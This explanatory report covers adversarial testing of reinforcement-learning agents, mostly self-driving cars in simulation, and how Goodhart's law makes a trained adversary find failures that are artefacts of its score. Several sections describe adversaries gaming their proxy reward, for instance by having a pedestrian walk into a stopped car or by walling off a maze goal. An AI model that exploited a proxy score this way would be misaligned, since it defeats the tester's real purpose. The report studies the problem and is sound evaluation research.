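# When an adversary is trained to make another agent fail: realistic failures and artefacts of the score

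## Training one agent to minimise another agent's reward

Adversarial testing looks for weaknesses in an AI agent by training a second agent, the adversary, to make it do badly. The first agent might drive a car, play Go, control a simulated robot or answer questions in a chat. Engineers freeze it, put it in a simulator with the adversary, and reward the adversary whenever the first agent loses, crashes or breaks a rule. Papers call the frozen agent the victim, the ego agent, the defender or the system under test. This report uses "tested agent" for all of these.

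The training method is usually reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent observes its environment and takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent observes again. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, now usually a neural network. As it acts, the agent receives numbers called rewards. One complete run, such as a game of Go or a drive across a junction, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Because most environments involve chance, the learning algorithm is designed to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. It does this by trial and error, making actions that preceded high returns more likely.

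Nothing in this procedure depends on what the rewards measure, so a tester can point it at someone else's misfortune. Write π for the tested agent's policy, α for the adversary's policy, and U(π, α) for the return that the tested agent can expect when the two meet. The adversary's objective, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, is then

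min over α of U(π, α).

Only α varies. In practice, the engineer sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the tested agent's reward and has the algorithm maximise it as usual.

The tester often cannot use the tested agent's original reward, because the agent's developers have not released it or because it contains small bonuses that only made sense during training. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) replace it with an indicator that is 1 if the tested agent completes its task or wins, and 0 otherwise. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead builds a substitute from the different paths by which the tested agent can end in failure. Even in the simplest version of the method, therefore, a person chooses the adversary's score, which is the number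 it optimises.

### Why a frozen opponent becomes part of the environment

Two agents acting in one world form a game, which is difficult for learning algorithms because each player's best move depends on what the other will do. Keeping one player's policy fixed removes this difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, make this argument for a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends only on the current state and both players' actions.

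Let s be the current state, a the adversary's action and b the tested agent's action. The rules of the game supply a probability P(s′ | s, a, b) for each possible next state s′, and a reward r(s, a, b) for the tested agent. From the adversary's side, b is the only obstacle to treating this as an ordinary one-player problem. But the tested agent has a fixed policy, so in state s it takes action b with a fixed probability π(b | s), and anyone can average over its choices:

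P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b

R′(s, a) = −Σ π(b | s) · r(s, a, b), summed over b

The action b no longer appears. This leaves a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, and a reward. Together these form a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning, so any algorithm for that problem can train an adversary.

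Suppose that the adversary drives a car and can cut in ten metres ahead of the tested car, which brakes in time in nine cases out of ten. The tested car loses 100 points in a collision and none in a near miss. Cutting in therefore earns the adversary 100 points with probability 0.1, or 10 on average. This average is the same whether the collisions result from a fault in the tested car's software or from ice on the road.

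The same method works when the adversary is not a player. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary adds a small bounded disturbance to each of the tested agent's actions, and training the adversary is again equivalent to solving a single-agent problem with the tested agent's reward negated. The adversary also doesn't need access to the tested agent's weights or activations. Gleave and colleagues only let their adversaries play against the tested agent. The researchers could write down the formula for P′ but could not compute it because π was a black box, so the adversary had to learn from experience.

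All this requires the other agent to be frozen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates the correspondences between games and single-agent problems that theorems support from those that only look right. Treating other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed, but it fails when they are learning too, because P′ then changes while the adversary trains. The assumption is reasonable for testing, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new problems, as Gleave and colleagues point out.

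### What minimising the other's reward means in different games

The formula is the same in every game, but the behaviour that it favours depends on how the two sides' interests are related.

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The adversary's own reward under the rules is therefore the negative of the tested agent's reward, and an adversary trained to minimise the tested agent's reward is playing to win, as any ordinary opponent would.

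In a cooperative task all players receive the same reward, so an adversary that minimises its partner's reward also minimises its own. The cooperative games in *VS-Bench* (2025), a collection of games for evaluating AI models, include Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own, and Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen. In Overcooked, the easiest way for an adversary to minimise the reward is to stop any food from leaving the kitchen.

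Most real encounters are mixed, meaning that the players' rewards are not identical but don't always add up to zero either. The usual example is traffic, where two drivers who reach a junction together each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Suppose each driver gets 1 point for crossing first, 0 for waiting and −100 for a collision. There are at least two ways to turn these payoffs into a score for an adversary. One is the negative of the tested agent's reward, as used so far. Another, which *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports from earlier work on games that are not zero-sum, is the adversary's own reward minus the tested agent's.

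| Adversary's behaviour | Its own payoff | Tested agent's payoff | Score if negated reward | Score if own gain minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a collision | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pushes in first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives way | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both columns use the same tested agent and junction. With the negated reward, colliding is by far the adversary's best choice, though no ordinary driver would accept the consequences. With the difference, its best choice is to push in, which is rude but familiar driving.

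The settings also differ in what a bad result implies about the tested agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, called the value of the game. A tested agent that averages less than this has played worse than it could have. Driving offers no such guarantee, since a sufficiently determined driver can hit almost anyone. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because, they write, even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games like driving.

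### What testers use an adversary for

One use is measurement. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability is the distance between the value of the game and the result that the agent gets against its worst possible opponent:

exploitability of π = v* − min over α of U(π, α),

where v* is the value of the game. (When a policy covers both seats at the table, the usual figure is the average of the two shortfalls.) The opponent that achieves the minimum is called a best response. To compute it exactly, a program must go through the whole tree of possible play, which for Go has around 10^170 decision points. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an adversary instead and take its results as an estimate.

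Apart from sampling noise, such an estimate can only err by being too low, because a trained adversary may miss the best attack but cannot beat it. Gleave and colleagues also note that their own method gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The size of the shortfall can vary a good deal. In Leduc poker, a game small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the adversary of Timbers and colleagues recovered more than 99 per cent of the exact figure for a randomly playing agent when it stored its estimates in a table, and about 86 per cent when it used a neural network. In a much larger poker game, it recovered 69 per cent against an agent that calls every bet. That agent is about as simple as a poker player can be, which is a reason for caution in treating a failed attack as a sign of safety.

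Exploitability is also a weaker guide to an agent's strength than its name suggests. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one line of play can beat with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their worst-case opponent, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much stronger player. They propose also considering how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

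Most adversaries in driving and robotics are used for a more practical purpose, finding faults before release. The tester wants scenarios, meaning complete test episodes that include everything the adversary did, which an engineer can replay and trace to a cause. Knowing the size of the loss is of little help if nobody can work out what to repair, so the adversary's score is only a means of finding these scenarios.

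Adversaries also serve as training partners. The tested agent then learns from the encounters, and the adversary looks for new weaknesses, either at the same time or in alternating rounds. In zero-sum games, ordinary self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, already creates some of this pressure. In cooperative games, self-play has the opposite effect. Lauffer and colleagues observe that partners who share a reward avoid each other's weak points, because exposing them would lower the reward for both, and the resulting agents are brittle with new partners. A related method trains a group of agents to do well with copies of themselves and badly with one another, in the hope that they will find different ways of doing the task and so give a learner more varied partners. A useless adversary does more damage in training than in measurement, because an agent can only learn from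 partners against whom some change in its own behaviour would have helped.

### Why testers search instead of waiting for failures

The obvious alternative is to run the agent many times under ordinary conditions and record what goes wrong. This works for poor agents but becomes very slow for good ones.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Regardless of fault, it reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, and 0.01 causing serious injury or death. At the second rate, a tester who only watched the cars would see roughly one serious crash every hundred million miles. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making such cars safe to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can unfold.

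Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, state that a tester who samples episodes at random needs at least N of them to be confident that an agent fails less often than once in N episodes. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent when n = 1/p. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes roughly 3/p episodes. One of their agents, a simulated human body that had to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need some 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the agent.

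Uesato and colleagues used an adversary that searched for starting positions likely to make the agent fall, rather than controlling an opponent. They trained a network to predict which positions were dangerous, using falls by earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent during training. They then drew many positions, ran the agent only from the one predicted to be most dangerous, and repeated this until it fell. For the median agent, this took 33 episodes. Across the agents they tested, the search needed a median of 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, and in a driving simulator it needed 198 times fewer. The method assumes that early versions fail in ways related to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues accept that it would not be enough where they do not.

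The same scarcity affects an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. If the tested agent almost never fails, an adversary that starts by acting at random almost never receives a reward, so it has little to learn from. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, a graded measure of danger that guides the search before any failure has occurred. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest point. A person has to choose this measure, which adds another way for what the adversary optimises to differ from what the tester cares about.

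Corso and colleagues distinguish finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. An adversary trained only to minimise reward does only the first. It does not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in real use, so a 90% success rate for the adversary is not evidence that the tested agent will fail 90% of the time once people use it. The adversary also does not survey the different ways the agent can fail. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), search methods of this kind tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe.

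The tester ends up with a recording of an episode in which the tested agent scored badly, produced by a process that selected for low scores. The failure is informative if it exposes a fault that matters outside the test. It may instead be an artefact of the score, the rules or the simulator, with no corresponding fault in the tested agent. The adversary's training cannot separate the two, because the tested agent's mistakes and the simulator's quirks both enter it as probabilities in P′.

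## Why the score and the purpose of the test come apart

A tester wants to learn about faults in the tested agent, but nobody knows how to write "a fault worth knowing about" as a reward. Testers score collisions, lost games or near misses instead, because a program can count them. *KG-ASG* (2026) reports that most adversary-driven methods in self-driving research still define a critical scenario by collisions, scalar rewards or simple measures of risk. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal.

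The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now apply the law so widely that its meaning has become vague. They use a narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

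### Four pedestrians at a crossing

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing and the adversary controls one pedestrian, who can behave in four ways. The numbers here are invented. The "best possible car" drives as well as the brakes, sensors and available time allow.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Collision probability, tested car | Collision probability, best possible car | Difference | Frequency per crossing |
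|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: walks into the side of the stopped car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| R: runs out from behind a van | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| H: hesitates mid-road | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| N: crosses normally | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | the remainder |

The adversary gets 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the tested car's collision probability. W, in which someone walks into a stationary car, has the highest expected score, and an adversary that trains long enough to distinguish 1.00 from 0.95 will settle on it. The engineer then receives a recording of a collision that reveals no fault in the car to repair.

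Each score is the sum of a part that better driving would have removed and a part that would have remained. These parts are 0.39 and 0.01 for H, and 0 and 1.00 for W. A point from either part gives the adversary the same credit.

Other criteria lead to different choices. H has the largest avoidable part, a quantity closely related to regret. N causes the most collisions in actual traffic, because nearly everyone crosses normally. In a million crossings, the tested car would hit about 999 pedestrians who behave as in N, 400 as in H, nine or ten as in R, and one as in W. But N isn't necessarily the best recording to give an engineer, because it produces a collision only about once in a thousand runs, while H produces one every two or three.

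Checking the score against ordinary traffic would not have exposed the problem. The correlation between the score and its avoidable part is 0.97 when crossings occur at their natural frequencies. Nearly all the variation comes from N and H, where the two almost agree, and W is too rare to affect the correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case for a language model with three possible outputs. The reward correlates with quality over the model's normal output, yet the highest reward, 0.64, goes to the lowest-quality output, which appears 2 per cent of the time.

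### Four ways for the relationship to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, all of which turn up in adversarial testing.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest proxy values also means choosing large errors. Driving simulators are noisy, since the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, which software engineers call flakiness. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search which runs each test on only one simulator risks evolving flaky tests. In an invented example, suppose 20 scenarios in a set of 10,000 expose a real fault and always fail, while the others fail by chance 1 per cent of the time. The tester records about 120 failures, about 100 of them from noise. Rerunning the failed tests removes nearly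 all of the noise, so this variant is easy to deal with if the tester thinks to do it.

The extremal variant appears when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where it tracked the goal. On ordinary drives, a small miss distance between two cars may well mean that the tested car reacted late, but the smallest distances come from drives in which the other car steered straight at it. *RCG* (2025) similarly criticises two scenario generators, CAT and SEAL, for over-optimising closeness to a collision or how far they push the tested car off course, which often produces unrealistic behaviour.

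Tests of image classifiers show the same effect. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) examined three programs that generate test images of digits. On average, 42 per cent of the images were invalid, and one program produced only invalid images. The paper used another neural network to classify images as valid or invalid, so these percentages depend on how well that network had learned what digits look like.

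In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which improves the results without any learning. Similarly, collisions in ordinary traffic partly reflect how well the cars drive, but an adversary can cause a collision that has nothing to do with the tested car's driving. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) gives the example of a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot, and warns that training a car on such unsolvable cases worsens its driving in normal traffic.

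In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into rules for a simulated two-lane highway. A collision is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked at less than a safe distance from the tested car, or accelerated into it from behind. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres, which is a fixed minimum of 5 metres plus the 5 metres a car covers during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Few human drivers could react that quickly, so a "valid" collision is one that a fast machine should have avoided.

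The adversarial variant requires a second agent with a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A tester who rewards an adversary for each failure creates a similar incentive, and the details of the score can make the problem worse. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a score with a large bonus for a collision and a term that favours early collisions, on the grounds that these are "typically more critical and harder to avoid". That term gives the adversary a higher score for leaving the tested car less time to react, although a separate penalty for unrealistic movement works against this.

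*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, left adversarial effects aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy strategically. But an adversary can exploit a score without strategic manipulation, much as people bred cobras to collect a bounty meant to reduce their number. If it tries enough behaviours, it will come across one that scores well without serving the purpose of the test, and training will reinforce that behaviour because of its score.

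*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the classification's adversarial category too broad and questions whether the regressional one has much to do with Goodhart's original point. The first criticism is partly right here, since an adversary produced every failure under discussion. The categories still help in choosing repairs, because repeating a run exposes noise but doesn't fix the problem of an adversary that rams the tested car every time.

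### Stronger search, poorer test

Goodhart's law usually comes up when the system being optimised is the product. For example, a cleaning robot trained on a bad reward becomes a bad cleaning robot. The adversary is a tool for testing another agent and won't be deployed itself. Training improves it only in the sense of raising its score, so more training can make the test results less useful.

The tester wants the adversary to look for situations that the tested agent handles badly. This search is easy to confuse with the Goodhart effect, which is a divergence between the adversary's score and the tester's purpose. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, draws a similar line between Goodhart's law and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. Maxwell adds that any classifier with an error rate above zero is in theory open to such attacks. If one classifier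 is right 99 per cent of the time and another, with unrelated errors, 99.9 per cent, then someone who looks for inputs on which they disagree will find the weaker one wrong about ten times out of eleven. An adversary can therefore be expected to find some failure in any imperfect agent, and the tester learns something only from which failure it finds.

The crossing shows how more search can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a tester draws some number of crossings at random from ordinary traffic, calculates the collision probability for each, and keeps the one with the highest. The last column below gives the average avoidable part of the crossing the tester keeps.

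| Crossings drawn | Most likely choice | Average avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N (99.9%) | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | H (63%) | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | H (90%) | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | R (57%) | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | W (63%) | 0.02 |
| 10,000,000 | W (over 99.9%) | 0.00 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but how much the tester can learn peaks at about ten thousand draws and then drops almost to nothing. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need millions of draws to reach the result in the bottom row, because it can choose W directly.

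Humeniuk and colleagues found something similar in their highway simulator. They compared a learned adversary, which chose its moves as the drive unfolded and earned a reward for every collision, with a genetic algorithm that fixed the whole sequence of moves in advance. Although the learned adversary could adapt, it found fewer valid failures on the same budget. They think the reward was the likely reason. A learned adversary whose reward favoured valid failures did beat the genetic algorithm, which supports their explanation, at least for the two simple driving programs they tested.

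A rise followed by a fall is common in reinforcement learning generally. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with geometry. They represent a policy as a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state (later steps count for less). The expected return is the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which its return increases fastest.

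Training on the proxy moves the policy through this solid in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. When the path reaches a face, beyond which no policy exists, it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. Each new face causes another turn, so a decline becomes more likely as training goes on.

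In one set of experiments with small artificial environments and randomly generated pairs of rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. This figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in driving simulators, but it shows that the effect is neither universal nor rare.

Karwowski and colleagues also proved a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. As long as each training step satisfies

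gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved through the solid ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy reward,

no true reward within that angle can have fallen. (The length is that of the reward written as a vector, after removing any component that doesn't affect the ranking of policies.) Once the ratio drops below the limit, some candidate for the true reward is getting worse, and training should stop. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment. It was also expensive, giving up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

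A tester using this rule would need a value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could estimate it. Here, engineers might grade a sample of recorded failures. The sample would have to include failures like W, because the score looks nearly perfect on ordinary crossings.

Whether hard optimisation does harm also depends on how the error in the proxy is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and calculate the average of G when M exceeds a high threshold m. If G and ξ follow normal distributions with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is greater than b, that average grows in proportion to m:

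average of G, given M > m ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Optimising the proxy M harder continues to improve the goal G, even though the correlation between M and G among the top cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, G falls to its minimum as M rises. They obtain the strong form when the discrepancy between M and G has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and its large values tend to accompany small values of G. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already derived a strong effect from heavy tails without that link between the discrepancy and G.

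Each crossing score splits into an avoidable and an unavoidable part in the same form, M = G + ξ. The two parts cannot add up to more than 1, so a scenario with a large unavoidable part has little room for an avoidable one. In this respect the split resembles the strong case, but only loosely, because Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorems concern quantities with no upper limit. Still, the resemblance suggests that adversaries may become less informative as tested agents improve. If the developers repaired the fault behind H, its score would drop from 0.40 to 0.01, while W would still score 1.00.

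Mistakes in the simulator cause the same problem as mistakes in the score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two models of how an environment responds to actions, which could be a simulator and the real road. If policies can vary continuously, and each model ranks some policies above others but the two rankings differ, then there must be two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. In testing, this means that some adversary causes more crashes than another in the simulator but fewer on the road. The theorem also covers two different reward functions, so it applies to a score and the purpose behind it. It proves only that such a pair exists, and doesn't establish whether training will find it or how large the difference will be.

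The paper gives a limit within which large reversals are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 1 percentage point in total, and the tester ignores reversals no larger than one step's maximum reward. The formula then rules out larger reversals for an effective horizon of 11 steps. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead the policy's rewards still carry much weight. At ten steps a second, 11 steps is about one second of driving.

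A theoretical result matches the hump in the table of crossings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers proxies that carry only limited information about the true goal. A sufficiently capable optimiser of such a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, but if the proxy is suitable, a sufficiently limited optimiser does better than the status quo. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, could be a reason for a tester to stop the search early, though it doesn't specify when to stop.

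### Five questions about a recorded failure

The crossing table contains more than the adversary's score uses, and each thing that the score leaves out suggests a question about any failure that an adversary finds:

1. Did it really occur? The table takes for granted that every recorded collision was a collision.
2. Could the tested agent have avoided it? The column for the best possible car answers this.
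3. Would a real agent act this way, given its own interests? A pedestrian has reasons to hesitate, and none to walk into a stopped car.
4. How often would it happen? The last column gives the frequency.
5. Does it reveal a fault that matters elsewhere? Nothing in the table answers this. If the car hits hesitating pedestrians because it expects everyone in the road to keep moving, it may also hit cyclists who stop to look behind them. An engineer has to find the cause to know.

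Answering one or two of these questions doesn't settle the rest. In the first case below, every answer is yes, and each of the other cases changes exactly one answer.

| Case | Occurred? | Avoidable? | In the other party's interests? | Common? | Fault matters elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian hesitates, and the car hits her because it expected her to keep walking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
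| The same car brakes late and stops just short of her, but the simulator draws her too large and records a collision | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside a school, a child chases a ball from behind a van; no car could have stopped, but this one also braked half a second late | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pedestrian looking at a phone steps out, and the car fails to brake although it has time | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
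| Somebody escaping from a burning building runs across the road, and the car fails to brake although it has time | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| A pedestrian hesitates, and the car hits her because of a wrong brake setting that exists only in the test version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Calling a test "unrealistic" is too vague, as the cases of the child and the pedestrian with the phone show. People behave in both ways, but the first collision was unavoidable and the second was against the pedestrian's own interests. A tester who discarded both cases would lose evidence of two real faults.

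Even W may be worth examining, because it could reveal a fault in the car's software. The collision happened, but no car could have prevented it, the pedestrian had no reason to cause it, and it occurs once in a million crossings. Suppose the car's log shows that its software had classified the approaching pedestrian as a lamp post. That mistake made no difference while the car was stationary, but it could kill somebody when the car is moving.

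## Failures that the tested agent could not have avoided

Whether a car could have avoided a collision depends on what "could" means. Driving researchers use three definitions, and the same recorded collision is often avoidable under one and unavoidable under another.

The broadest standard of avoidability is physical feasibility. A collision was avoidable in this sense if, given how everyone else moved, the car could have followed some path without crashing, within the limits of its tyres, brakes and steering. This holds even if no driver would have known to take that path.

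Regret compares the tested agent with a better agent in the same position. With U(π, α) again standing for the return that the tested agent can expect against the adversary,

regret(π, α) = max over π′ of U(π′, α) − U(π, α),

where π′ is any policy that could drive the same vehicle with the same sensors. A failure is avoidable in this sense to the extent that regret is above zero.

The car was at fault if it broke a rule of proper conduct in the lead-up to the crash, for instance by following too closely. Judging fault involves no comparison with another path or another driver.

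Three invented collisions separate these versions:

| Collision | Physically avoidable? | Would a better driver have done better? | Did the car break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry bursts through the central barrier and hits the car, which was following the vehicle ahead too closely | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody runs out from behind a van, and the car, at a sensible speed, could have missed her only by swerving before she came into view | Yes | No | No |
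| A van fails to brake behind the car at a red light, and an alert driver would have pulled into the empty lane alongside | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether avoiding a collision is feasible also depends on when the car may begin its manoeuvre. With enough notice, a driver can avoid nearly any collision, if only by not driving, so anyone who uses this version has to fix a starting moment.

### Collisions with a car that behaved properly

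Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way in which a system can fail. Engineers first used it on software that keeps aircraft apart. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every time step, an adversary sets the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. Its reward has three parts:

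- 0 when a collision occurs;
- −log(1 + M) for each step before that, where M measures how far the adversary's choices lie from average behaviour, relative to how much such behaviour normally varies;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian) if time runs out without a collision.

The adversary is therefore already penalised for unlikely actions, but this is a weak safeguard against absurd results because the penalty for failing to cause a collision is much larger. A step with M = 3 adds a penalty of 1.4, and a hundred such steps add 139, while failing to cause a collision adds at least 10,000. In practice the adversary learns to cause a collision by whatever means it takes, and the penalty for unlikely actions only affects which collision it causes.

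This exposed a real weakness in Koren and colleagues' car, which ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, so people who moved quickly off the kerb could surprise it. With a better car, there are fewer such collisions to find. The most likely collision left may then be one that the pedestrian causes, and the penalty for unlikely actions does not rule it out.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They put two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, counted an approach to within half a metre as a failure, and had the search return 25 failures. In all 25, the front car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then moved up to the car. This is essentially behaviour W from the crossing example, and it came from a search that penalised unlikely actions.

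To steer the search towards collisions that were the car's fault, they needed a definition of blame that a program could check. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It starts from the premise that no car can guarantee it will avoid every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it close in, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying off the road.

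The law of negligence handles this by requiring reasonable care, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn that duty into five rules. A driver must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. A driver must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

Most of the work lies in turning these rules into arithmetic. The safe distance behind another vehicle is the gap that still allows the rear car to stop if the front one suddenly brakes hard:

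d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The other letters are limits: a is the most that the rear car may accelerate while its driver responds, b the least that it must then brake, and B the hardest braking that its driver has to expect from the vehicle ahead. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has the time ρ in which to respond and must then brake by at least b. If both vehicles respond as the rules require, they cannot collide, so whenever two vehicles do collide at least one of them is to blame.

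Whether the tested car is at fault may depend on the numbers in the formula. Suppose a heavy box falls onto the road 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second, about 25 miles per hour, and the driver brakes one second later. By then the box is 4 metres away, and the car needs 9 metres to stop at Corso and colleagues' braking rate of 0.7 g, so it hits the box. The car has broken no rule if the permitted response time is one second, but it is at fault if that time is zero, the value Corso and colleagues used because their simulated car had no built-in delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

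Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the time steps. They trained one adversary with the old reward and one with the new, drew 1,000 sequences of actions from each, and examined those that ended in a collision. With the old reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time.

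In one collision found with the new reward, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Corso and colleagues consider this a much more relevant failure and attribute it to sensor noise. But the adversary chose that noise, so an engineer would still need to check whether real sensors make such errors before blaming the driving software.

The rules can also excuse poor driving. Corso and colleagues implemented only those about distances along and across the road, which require a car to respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. When someone steps sideways into the path of a car that is already close, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the rules, taken literally, require the car not to drift sideways but don't require it to brake. The fifth Mobileye rule would cover this case, because it requires the car to avoid any accident that it safely can. But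 a program that enforced this rule would have to work out which accidents the car could have avoided, and a test of fault was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Their other change to the reward had nothing to do with blame. The adversary earned more for a failure whose paths differed from those of earlier failures, measured by cutting each path into segments and averaging the distances between corresponding segments. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, this gave the following results:

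| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The search for varied failures found ten that may point to weaknesses in the driving software, but 60 per cent of the results still involved pedestrians who had approached a car. The measure of variety compares routes, so two people who walk up to the same stationary car from different directions can count as different failures.

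### A second agent as the standard of comparison

Regret requires no rulebook, but it is defined using the maximum return over all possible policies, which nobody can compute for a task like driving. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) approximates this maximum with a second trained agent. Its method, PAIRED, produces practice environments for an agent that is still learning. In the main experiments these are mazes, which an adversary builds by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.

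An adversary with the usual negated reward learns to build mazes with the goal walled off. No agent can solve such a maze, so the adversary gets the highest possible score, and its reward gives it no reason to build anything else. Agents trained against it learned to solve mazes about as complex as those solved by agents trained on random layouts.

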